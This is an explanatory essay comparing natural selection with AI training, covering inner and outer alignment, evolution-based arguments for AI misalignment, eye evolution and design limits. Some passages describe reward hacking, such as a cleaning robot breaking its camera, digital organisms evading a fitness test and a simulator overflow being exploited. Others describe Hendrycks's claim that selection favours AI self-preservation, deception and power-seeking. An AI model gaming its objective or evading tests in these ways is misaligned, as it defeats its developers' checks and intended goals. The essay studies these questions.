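# Evolution as an analogy for AI training, and whether AI can be designed to pursue intended goals

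## Natural selection, AI training and the arguments that link them

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. Over several billion years it produced eyes, brains and human desires without anyone planning them. Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) in a way that looks broadly similar. They choose a score and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well, rather than writing down how it should think. They then study the result.

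Since at least 2003, people worried about AI safety have drawn lessons from this likeness. The best-known lesson is pessimistic: humans mostly do not care about spreading their genes, so an AI system may not care about what its makers trained it for. Other writers use the history of life to judge how suddenly AI abilities might grow, or how much of a complicated system a designer can decide in advance. Critics reply that the two processes differ too much to support any of these conclusions. Both sides often treat several arguments as one, "the evolution analogy", but the arguments rest on different facts, so one can be wrong even if another is right.

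### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Charles Darwin's examples, in which wolves with unusually long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They therefore leave more offspring, many of which also have long legs, and the trait spreads over the generations. Suppose one wolf in ten starts out with long legs, each pup inherits its leg length from one parent, and long-legged wolves raise three pups for every two that other wolves raise. The long-legged share then rises from 10 to about 14 per cent in one generation and to about 86 per cent after ten, although no wolf is trying to bring this about.

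In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions. Individuals must vary in their bodies or behaviour, some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment, and the offspring of parents who did well must tend to do well too. A population evolves while all three hold. Philosophers have since found exceptions, such as populations that meet the conditions yet settle at a stable mixture of types, but the list is still the usual starting point.

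Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't include genes, or even life. He pointed to experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, some of which were copied faster than the original under particular conditions and came to dominate the mixture.

The same molecules help to explain fitness, which measures how well a heritable variant, or its carrier, reproduces in a given environment. With a certain inhibiting chemical in the tube, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and one mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present, so a fitness figure must specify the environment. Fitness also differs from luck. A long-legged wolf that lightning kills as a pup leaves no descendants,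 but few biologists would call it unfit. One reading discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fitness treats it as a propensity, roughly the number of offspring to expect rather than the number actually produced.

*Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, an introduction for philosophers of biology, begins with the puzzle of how selection could have produced insect species in which many individuals never reproduce. This is hard to explain by counting only an individual's own offspring, but selection can also favor helping relatives, because they share genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *An Alien God* (2007). Siblings share half their genes. A gene that leads its carrier to give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three can therefore spread, since half of three is more than one. Inclusive fitness is fitness that also counts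 effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. AI writers often call it "inclusive genetic fitness".

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, such as a wolf's long legs or its hunger. If the deer disappear and only burrowing prey remain, wolves will still have long legs for many generations, whether or not they are still useful. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", in a passage that the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* reproduces. (LessWrong is an internet forum where much of the debate about AI and evolution has taken place.) An animal does what its adaptations lead it to do, without working out in each case what would leave the most descendants.

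A wolf that sees a deer on a hillside may run for the stream to cut it off, though no gene carries instructions for that deer or that stream. Two processes are involved here. The outer process shapes a system, and for the wolf this is selection over thousands of generations. The inner process runs inside the resulting system, and for the wolf this is its own perceiving, learning and choosing. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an everyday example in which evolution supplied the author's hunger and the author figured out the trip to the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese. The inner process in this example aims at food, not fitness. Food is a proxy, which means that it was correlated with reproductive success during selection and the animal pursues it instead.

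### How developers make a language model

A language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very large formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Developers choose a training objective, which is the loss or reward used to score the model's behaviour during training, and use gradient descent to set the parameters rather than setting them by hand.

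Gradient descent is the training method that moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the measured error. The physicist Masanori Hanada, in his lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark with a ball. The position of the ball stands for the parameters and the height of the ground for the error. Let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. In symbols, each step replaces every parameter $\theta_i$ with

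$$\theta_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $J$ is the error, the derivative gives the slope of the ground in the direction of that one parameter, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. With small enough steps the error goes down. The ball may still come to rest in a hollow that is not the lowest point in the landscape. In practice developers compute the slope from a small random batch of data at a time, which costs less and also jolts the ball out of some hollows.

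Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. That makes the loss 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Many abilities help with this prediction. Web pages sometimes give a sentence in French and then its English translation, so a model that can translate will predict such pages better. GPT-2 learned some translation this way, without any training aimed at it.

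A pretrained model is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because such text often continues that way. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. An early project used 62 datasets, though a later one got good results from only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. Developers then train the model using rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use a program to check answers and reward the model for correct ones.

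As Hanada points out, the mathematics changes less between the stages than one might expect. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is the one from pretraining, except that the model's own responses replace the human text and each counts in proportion to its reward. (Strictly, the method now climbs towards reward, which comes to the same thing as descending on its negative.)

This procedure uses only the training objective, which can differ from the intended goal, meaning what the developers want the system to pursue. Hanada discusses a standard hypothetical cleaning robot whose makers reward it whenever it detects no trash. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning or by breaking its own camera. Breaking the camera is an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

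Even with a correct objective, a network can learn the wrong thing. Another of Hanada's examples uses photographs of huskies, which tend to have snow in them. Suppose all the dogs in a training set stand in snow and none of the cats do. A network that responds "dog" to snow will then get the same perfect training score as one that recognises dogs. Snow has become a proxy for dogs, and the mistake shows only after a distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets, such as when the network is shown a cat in snow. In a passage on LessWrong's *Evolution* page, Yudkowsky uses the same vocabulary for candy bars, which he describes as outside the "training dataset" on which human taste formed.

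The intended goal, the training objective and whatever the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything, can all differ. Specialists call a match between the goal and the objective outer alignment, and a match between the objective and the system's own aims inner alignment. A failure of inner alignment requires an inner process with aims, for example in a model that plans before it answers. Hanada writes that gradient descent does not guarantee that those aims match the objective, since they only have to agree with it on the training data.

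### Four arguments from evolution

The most discussed argument is about goals. Natural selection favored reproduction, but it produced humans, who seek food and love, follow their curiosity and use contraception. Similarly, an AI system trained on one objective may score well during training but pursue another goal. The argument's best-known advocates are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the idea earlier, on 31 December 2003, when he asked a mailing list why people are not "faithful servants of our genes" and what that failure could teach anyone hoping to build a friendly superintelligence. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* (2026), Dai recalls that hardly anyone noticed and guesses that MIRI rediscovered the idea around 2016.

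Soares is also associated with an argument about pace. Humans reshape the world in ways that chimpanzees do not, and their skills extend far beyond anything their ancestors faced. AI abilities may likewise extend suddenly to domains far from training, where the methods that kept the AI aligned no longer work. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, called this the "sharp left turn". According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, he was elaborating on a point from Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons to expect disaster.

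Another argument concerns design. Selection produced eyes and brains, which are intricate working systems, without anyone specifying them. If a comparable process produces AI systems, their developers may end up with something that works very well but that they neither specified nor can fully predict. Darwin made the biological part of this argument. AI writers usually cite *An Alien God*, which dozens of later LessWrong posts link to. It describes at length how differently a process without foresight builds things from the way an engineer would.

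Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, is best known for arguing that natural selection will act on AI systems after training. He argues that companies and users will copy, modify and discard these systems, and that the variants best at spreading will become more common. In his view, this selection will favour selfish behaviour, so some misalignment is bound to appear whatever the developers intended. Hendrycks (2024) lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking among the traits that would help an AI to propagate. Others have begun to model the idea mathematically. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while humans allocate resources, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when selection would preserve AIs that serve people even when doing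 so reduces their own replication.

### What an argument by analogy must show

Hendrycks argues that AI systems themselves vary, multiply and pass on their traits. We can check this by asking whether Lewontin's conditions hold for them, so the argument does not really need an analogy. The arguments about goals, pace and design do rely on one, because they infer from something that happened in the history of life that something similar will happen in AI training.

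According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with a source and a target that are alike in some known respects, and concludes that a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. Such an argument can't be judged by the number of likenesses. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments do too.

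Whether an analogy can carry a feature over from its source to its target depends on why the source has that feature. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse required a causal link, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature. She also required that no known difference between source and target remove something essential to that link. Physicists once worked out the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's account, that comparison stopped being acceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha later relaxed her rule because good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. His version allows any kind of link, but one must state it explicitly and have reason to think the same link could hold in the target.

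Selection and gradient descent both improve a score by small steps, but that similarity is not enough to support the argument about goals. The argument also requires identifying what in human evolution left people pursuing proxies, and checking whether AI training shares it. One possible cause is that selection acts on results regardless of motives, and the same could be said of a training objective. Another is that a genome is much too small to specify the wiring of a brain, whereas developers adjust a network's parameters directly. The analogy with AI is close if the first cause explains the proxies, and very weak if the second does. The argument about pace needs a similar account of what set off the human jump. The argument about design raises the question of whether eyes and brains went unspecified because they are too complicated to specify, or just because nobody was around to do it.

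Whether the analogy succeeds also depends largely on how much it has to prove. Darwin compared natural selection with the work of animal breeders, and said that the comparison made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", enough to make it worth testing against the facts. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice accepts a similarly modest version of the argument about goals. Peralice agrees that a process that picks things by some criterion *can* produce things whose goals are not to satisfy that criterion, but rejects any stronger conclusion.

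Analogies also become less useful once direct evidence is available. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, remarks that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for better arguments. Peralice gives the example of war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next war but an absurd way to estimate the toll of a current war when even rough counts exist. Peralice thinks evolution may have been a fair starting point for guesses about AI in 2005, but that even poor evidence from the trained models we now have is worth more than the analogy.

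## How selection builds complex organs without a plan

Long legs are easy to explain by natural selection, because slightly longer legs are already slightly better. An eye is harder to explain, because it has a lens, a pupil, a retina and a nerve, and a lens seems useless without a retina behind it. Darwin counted "organs of extreme perfection and complication" as a difficulty for his theory. He answered that they developed through many intermediate forms, each useful to the animal that had it, though sometimes for a different purpose from the one the organ serves now.

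Selection can't keep a half-built part just because it will be useful in a million years. Explaining the eye by selection therefore requires a path from something simple to something complicated on which practically every step is beneficial when it occurs.

The parts of an organ can come to depend on one another as it evolves. A patch of light-sensitive cells is somewhat useful without a lens, and a weak lens makes it more useful. Once the lens forms a sharp image, the eye benefits from a retina packed with much finer cells, which would not have helped when the image was blurred. From then on, losing either part would ruin the eye, even though the animal's ancestors did without a lens for a long time.

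### Nilsson and Pelger's model of the eye

In *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger worked out such a path and estimated how long it would take. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. An animal with this patch can tell light from dark but can barely tell where the light comes from.

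If the patch sinks into a shallow pit, the walls shade different cells depending on the direction of the light. Each small increase in depth makes this effect stronger. Once the pit is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening helps more than deepening the pit further, and the pit gradually turns into a pinhole camera. A smaller pinhole gives a sharper but darker image, so narrowing it eventually stops helping. In the model, the clear material that fills the cup then becomes slightly denser in one place and starts to bend the light. This helps a little even when the bending is far too weak to focus an image, and further small changes lead to a round lens with the retina at the right distance behind it.

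Nilsson and Pelger used optics to check that the changes kept improving the eye's resolution, the fineness of detail it can pick out. They measured the total change in steps of 1 per cent. Doubling a length takes 70 such steps, since $1.01^{70}$ is about 2. The whole path took 1,829 steps, which is as much change as stretching a single length to 80 million times its original size.

To convert steps into generations they used a standard formula from the genetics of breeding. The change in a trait per generation, as a fraction of its average, is

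$$R = h^2 \, i \, V = 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005.$$

Here $h^2$ is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, $i$ is the strength of selection (how far the parents differ from the population average, in standard deviations), and $V$ is the standard deviation divided by the average. With these values, a trait changes by 0.005 per cent per generation. Compounded at that rate, the change reaches a factor of 80 million after about 364,000 generations. For a small sea animal with one generation a year, that takes less than half a million years. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years.

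Nilsson and Pelger called their estimate pessimistic because they assumed weak selection and let only one feature change at a time. But their model also leaves out several difficulties. Its starting patch already contains working light-sensitive cells, whose origin it does not explain. It has no genes and assumes that suitable variation keeps turning up. It also omits the brain that has to use a sharper image, the muscles that move and focus the eye, and the resources needed to grow and run all this. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article for biology teachers and students, stresses that the work is a theoretical model, though popular accounts have sometimes called it a computer simulation. No population of eyes evolved in it. Nilsson and Pelger showed that a short, continuous path of improvements exists, as far as the optics go, but not that any animal followed it.

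### The 2003 experiment with self-copying programs

Biologists can rarely check every step in the history of a real organ, because the intermediate forms are extinct. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem by studying programs that copy themselves, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each of these digital organisms is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. It copies itself one instruction at a time, sometimes with errors, and each new copy replaces another organism nearby. The organisms compete for processing time, and an organism runs faster if it can perform certain logic functions on numbers it reads in. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match.

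EQU is a reasonable analogue of a complex organ because only one of the 26 available instructions performs any logic, and the shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. The ancestor of every population had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. It could not perform any of the functions.

Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. The researchers then ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations produced more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. But there are roughly $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so trying more of them hardly matters without rewards for simpler functions. No particular simple function was essential, however. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them, 124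 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

They also examined one successful population in detail. Its first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The organism's parent differed from it by a single instruction, so the other 34 were already in place, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions. Someone who saw only this organism, and not its ancestors, might well conclude wrongly that all 35 had to come together at once.

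In the same lineage, 18 of the 111 mutational steps that led to EQU lowered fitness. Most of these did very little harm and may have spread only because a helpful mutation soon appeared in the same program. But the step immediately before EQU broke one of the simple functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, and the next mutation in their line produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, and EQU disappeared. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation right before it, and in three of those EQU depended on that mutation.

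The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the program, so a mutation that is harmful now can be necessary for the next one to be beneficial. Selection would normally remove the harmful mutation first, but in these three cases the next mutation arrived in time. It also helped that the organisms reproduce asexually, since sex would tend to separate the two mutations. The rule that every step must be beneficial is therefore slightly too strict. A lineage can survive a brief drop in fitness with some luck, but none of the 50 populations evolved EQU without rewards along the way.

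An obvious objection is that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding exactly the functions from which EQU can be built. Lenski and colleagues reply that the theory requires useful intermediate stages, so an experiment testing it should include them. This seems right as a defence of the mechanism, but it leaves open how often such stages occur in nature.

In artificial evolution, nobody plans the final design, but engineers plan much of the process that produces it. Lumbreras, Oviedo and Jeavons (2026), in *The Design Argument Revisited through Evolutionary Computation*, write that artificial evolution can sometimes reach a complex solution without a series of intermediate improvements, if engineers keep the population varied and select less strongly against poor performers. They also warn that these methods generally fail on default settings. Someone has to choose the population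 size, the mutation rate, the measure of success and, most importantly, the code that turns a list of numbers into a design. If that code is bad, the process may be unable to reach valid designs at all.

### Eyes that evolve in simulated animals

Three decades later, Nilsson co-authored *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), which describes a real simulation. It evolved eyes in simple virtual animals that had to use them. Each animal's genes set the number, position and structure of its eyes, and the outer process selects and mutates these genes over the generations. Within a generation, each animal starts with an untrained neural network and learns to move around by reinforcement learning, with up to a million steps of practice. Its average reward afterwards is its fitness. An eye therefore counts as better only if the animal can learn to use it, a condition the 1994 model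 did not include.

In every population, the animals began with one eye containing one light sensor. In one task they had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of them had seven eyes spread around the body, each with four sensors. In another task they had to tell food from similar-looking poison, and the populations evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with 225 sensors.

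The researchers then fixed the number and position of the eyes, kept the food task and let only the pupil change. The pupil shrank until the eye was nearly a pinhole, and performance levelled off because the image was too dark. From generation 30 they also let a transparent element in the eye vary. Performance dropped at first because the random shapes spoiled the image. By about generation 50 the shapes had become slightly convex, and they later developed into proper lenses behind fairly wide pupils. The eyes followed the same order as Nilsson and Pelger's path, from open cup to pinhole to lens, but selection acted on how well the animals found food, not on how sharp their eyes were.

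Tiwary and colleagues wrote reward functions that score their simulated animals higher for getting closer to food and lower for touching poison or a wall. They also decided which features of an eye could mutate and when lenses became possible. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* said the creatures "weren't given any instructions", which is true of the eyes but misleading about the rest.

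The evolutionary biologist Lauren Sumner-Rooney, who was not involved, praised the work in *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*. She said older models treated vision in isolation, whereas this one "much more closely approximates how biology really works". The model still falls some way short of real biology. The maze-runners' eyes resemble those of the Strepsiptera, an unusual group of insects, rather than the compound eyes of a typical insect. Tiwary and colleagues suspect this is because they left out several things that make compound eyes successful, such as the pooling of signals between neighbouring nerve cells.

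### Old parts and awkward routes

Selection can only modify what is already there, and the results show signs of their origins. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works from a plan with materials and tools meant for the job. One of his examples is the lung, which began in fish that swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. The lens of the eye also reuses existing material. A major protein in a duck's lens is an enzyme that handles the products of sugar breakdown elsewhere in the body, and it also serves as lens material because it happens to be stable and transparent.

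Some results of selection look like mistakes. In humans and all other vertebrates, the retina is back to front. The light-sensitive cells point away from the light, which has to pass through a layer of nerve cells and fibres to reach them. The fibres then leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus also has a camera-like eye, but its nerve fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. The difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and the octopus retina folds in from the skin. Biologists disagree about how bad the vertebrate arrangement is, because it also puts the light-sensitive cells right next to a layer that renews their worn-out parts.

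The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a clearer case. It carries signals from the brain to the voice box, which is a short distance away, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and their hearts moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Lengthening the nerve slightly at each stage was a small change, while moving it to the other side of the artery would have meant rearranging the embryo in one step.

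Such leftovers also turn up in software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. One creature swam well but had a tiny, useless fin on its back. The fin had started out as a large random block that got in the way. The software did not allow mutations to remove a body part, so a series of mutations instead shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

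### Circuits nobody understood and scores nobody intended

The laryngeal nerve makes sense once one knows its history, but some products of artificial evolution are much harder to explain. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. Adrian Thompson used a chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. His program tested each candidate circuit on the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones and bred from the best. He left out the usual rules of circuit design so that the circuits could exploit any physical behaviour of the silicon.

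After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did the job perfectly. To find out how it worked, he switched off some parts that had no connection to the rest, assuming that they did nothing. The performance got worse. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit relied on subtle electromagnetic influence between its parts, on manufacturing quirks of that one chip, and on the temperature of the lab. A human designer would not have thought of using these effects and would probably not have known how.

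Other evolved circuits, like Thompson's, have been hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators and found it "difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits work". Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The engineer Jason Lohn told Salon that engineers were split between those who will accept a black box that does what they need and those who want to understand it first.

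These circuits did what their makers wanted, but in other cases the measure of success rewarded something else. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and he scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and stiff and fell over, some of them with a somersault that carried them farther. A tall body moves fast for a moment as it falls, and it is much easier to evolve than a pair of working legs. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began, and later populations evolved more interesting ways to move.

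In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on the deck of a carrier. He expected it to take a long time, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator gave good scores for low mechanical stress, but any force too large for it to store rolled over to zero. The evolved controllers exploited this by producing forces that would have torn a real aircraft apart but that the simulator recorded as zero.

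Lehman and colleagues chose striking stories from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often such failures happen. They believe, though, that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Animal breeders have had similar experiences, and AI developers call the problem reward hacking. In many of these cases, the researchers could fix the measure once they had seen the result.

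Selection can thus produce something that works without anyone understanding how, and it favours success on the criterion as measured, whatever the person who chose the criterion intended. We can't infer from either point what goals the product has, if any. Thompson's circuit separates two tones and has no goals. Sims's creatures did very well on the score they were bred for, but that score differed from his intended goal. The argument that an AI may not care about what its makers trained it for concerns a different gap, between the score and the system's own aims. Finding that gap requires a system that has aims and some way to distinguish them from the score.

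One story in the collection is easy to misread on this point. While researching high mutation rates, Charles Ofria, who also worked on the 2003 experiment, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test every mutant in a separate environment and delete any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the test inputs random. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally had to track copying rates down each family line and delete organisms that copied too fast while the experiment was running.

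A person who did this would be cheating, but these short programs have no idea of a test or of Ofria. Programs that happened to halt on certain inputs survived, and the others didn't. Behaviour that looks deceptive is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of an intention to deceive. Selection can still produce aims, since it produced ours. The virtual animals of Tiwary and colleagues come a little closer to the case that matters, because they learn during their lives. But the researchers measured only how well the animals reached the food, and did not test what the animals would head for if food and reward were separated.

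## Whether deliberate design can match what evolved

The eye evolved without a designer, but that doesn't mean nobody could have designed one. If a competent engineer could have, the history of life is very weak evidence that AI developers can't decide in advance what a complicated system will do.

Top-down design means specifying a system's parts and functions in advance so that it meets stated requirements. Engineers designing a bridge work out the load, choose each beam to carry its share, and can predict what would happen if a beam failed. Natural selection has no stated requirements. Variants that reproduced poorly disappeared, so the traits needed for reproduction were, in effect, required. Training an AI system combines elements of both processes, since developers specify a requirement in the form of a score, but gradient descent finds the parts that meet it.

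### The eye and the camera

A good camera has a higher resolution than the human eye, distorts the image less, can zoom in on distant objects and has no blind spot. For years, camera makers put a digital sensor's metal wiring in front of the light-sensitive silicon, where it blocked some of the light, much as the nerve fibers in a vertebrate's retina lie in front of its light-sensitive cells. They fixed this by turning the chip over. No vertebrate has evolved the same fix, because selection would need a series of useful intermediate steps, while an engineer can start again with a new design.

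Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers of a research programme called AI Safety Camp, replies that this comparison counts only what camera makers were trying to achieve. An eye heals after a scratch, cleans itself, assembles itself in the embryo and runs on chemicals from its surroundings. A camera with a flat battery and no charger nearby takes no pictures. (Ellen uses the example in support of a much larger claim, that selection would defeat any attempt to control advanced AI.)

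Much of this is a difference in requirements. Photographers can buy another lens, so few of them would pay for one that heals. Customers did want self-cleaning, and many cameras now shake the dust off their own sensors. But lack of interest doesn't explain everything on Ellen's list. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s, and engineers have found the idea attractive ever since. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from surrounding raw materials, which bacteria do all the time. So the eye does show a gap in what engineers can do today, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent. In 1900 birds could fly and nobody had yet built a working airplane, but engineers soon learned how.

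One could measure whether engineers usually catch up with evolution, and how fast. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a plan to do this by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, but reports no results. It lists 32 candidate problems, including flying, pumping blood, detecting light and sticking to things. For each one, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match it and double it, and what their progress looked like around the time they matched it. The group also planned to ask how efficient the first matching machines were, how long engineers then took to make them more efficient than the natural version, and how similar the two designs were. Consistent patterns across many technologies would give some basis for guessing about artificial minds.

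AI Impacts later finished a case study of flight, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which originally compared two animals with nine machines. The best animal was two to eight times better than the best machine, measured by mass times distance per unit of energy. "Evolution mostly won", wrote Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, in *Flights of wonder*. But an October 2022 update includes ten machines, and the best of them is 50 times better than the best animal on the same measure. By distance per unit of energy, ignoring mass, the best animal is still about 200 times better than the best machine.

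The choice of measure therefore changes the result by a factor of 10,000, and the choice of machines can reverse it. Neither measure is wrong, but leaving out mass favours anything tiny, and how far a butterfly can fly on a little food doesn't matter to an airline that wants to move 300 people. We have to say what the product is for before we can ask whether design has matched evolution.

### Why some systems may be too hard to design

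A more general argument for limits on design is that engineers can't check every way a machine's parts might interact. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and about $10^{30}$ possible groups of parts, any of which might do something together that its members don't do separately. In 1996, for example, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch because of guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed faster, and a number grew too large for the 16 bits that the programmers had reserved for it.

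Engineers also have to know what requirements a design must meet. For half a billion years, natural selection tested eyes against whatever happened to the animals that had them, including dust, infection, darkness and blows to the head. An engineer working from a written specification would have to anticipate all these conditions. In practice, designers miss some requirements and find out later, often from customers.

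People may also never think of the right mechanism. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit relied on effects that a human designer would have tried to suppress. Malmesbury (2025), in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, argues that living things can be hard for engineers to design because they are too simple rather than too complicated. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or a little over a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs. Programmers write much longer programs by keeping the parts separate, so that they can think about one at a time. A compact mechanism in which every part does several jobs is hard to find that way.

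These are good reasons to expect a first design to fail, but weaker reasons to expect the tenth to fail, because engineers test, find mistakes and revise. Ariane 5 went on to become one of the most reliable rockets of its time. But revision only works when people can notice and survive the failures. The argument is therefore stronger for advanced AI than for rockets if, as some writers think, such an AI might hide its faults or do irreparable damage the first time it fails.

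### Parts that engineers can understand separately

Counting groups of parts also exaggerates the difficulty if most parts hardly affect one another. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls from customers keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

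Suppose there is a chance $p$ of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of parts he must add to finish an assembly of $n$ parts is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts for every watch. Hora has to finish 111 small assemblies at about 10.6 additions each, or fewer than 1,200 in total. Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. (Simon's own rougher estimate was 4,000.)

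Simon told the story to explain why complex things that evolve tend to consist of stable, nearly separable units, with strong interactions inside each unit and weak ones between them. The same arrangement helps a designer by reducing the number of interactions to consider. A thousand parts that all affect one another form 499,500 pairs, while Hora's 111 assemblies have 45 pairs each, or 4,995 in total. Large aircraft depend on this arrangement. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no single person understands them all. Airlines could order it with engines from any of three manufacturers because the engine and the rest of the aircraft meet at a well-defined boundary.

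Organisms are modular too, up to a point. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, cite a 1995 experiment in which biologists switched on a regulatory gene in the wrong places in fruit flies, and eyes grew there. A simple signal from the gene is enough to start a process that other genes carry out, and the gene itself contains no plan of the eye. Biologists call this loose connection weak linkage. It allows evolution to move, repeat or combine parts without rebuilding each one.

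Selection does not always produce modules, however. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits on a computer. Circuits that had to solve one fixed problem usually came out tangled. The researchers then switched every 20 generations between two problems that combined the same smaller problems in different ways. These circuits evolved separate modules for the smaller problems and could adapt to each switch with a few wiring changes. Whether we can take an evolved system apart and understand it seems to depend on the problems it had to solve as it evolved.

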